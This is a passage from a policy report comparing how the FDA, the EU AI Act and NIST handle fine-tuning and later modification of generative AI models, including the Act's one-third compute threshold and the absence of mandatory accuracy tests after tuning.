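The guidance covers AI devices in general, and rules for generative AI are still under discussion. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess generative AI devices before and after they reach the market. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency notes in its discussion paper that a device can change through its underlying model, prompts, retrieval or guardrails. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that monitoring may need to cover the foundation model on which the manufacturer's own model is built. The discussion paper sets no requirements,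 and comments are due by October 19.

The EU AI Act treats modified general-purpose models mainly according to how much compute the modification used. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a company modifying someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, the company has to document only "the changes made and new training data used". WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes the threshold as a sign of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

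Hardly any customer will reach this threshold. The Olmo 3 base model was trained on about six trillion tokens, so a customer training all the weights of the 7B version would need about two trillion tokens to reach it. A company with ten million tokens of support conversations would use about 1/200,000 of that. But even a small amount of tuning can affect accuracy. For Med-PaLM, 65 examples were enough to cut omissions by two thirds.

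The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, says the developer's own later fine-tuning is "part of the same model's lifecycle, never a new model". The developer must keep its technical documentation up to date throughout that lifecycle. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that a company whose modification of such a model exceeds the compute threshold takes on all the systemic-risk duties. These evaluations concern systemic risks and need not show whether a tuning stage made ordinary answers less accurate. High-risk AI systems come under separate provisions of the Act.

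In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary profile for managing generative AI risks in 2024. It suggests reassessing a model's risks after fine-tuning, but sets no limit on how much accuracy a model may lose. None of the three frameworks requires a test after every tuning stage. Unless a contract requires such tests, a developer has to impose them on itself, as OpenAI did when it tightened its release checks after the GPT-4o update.
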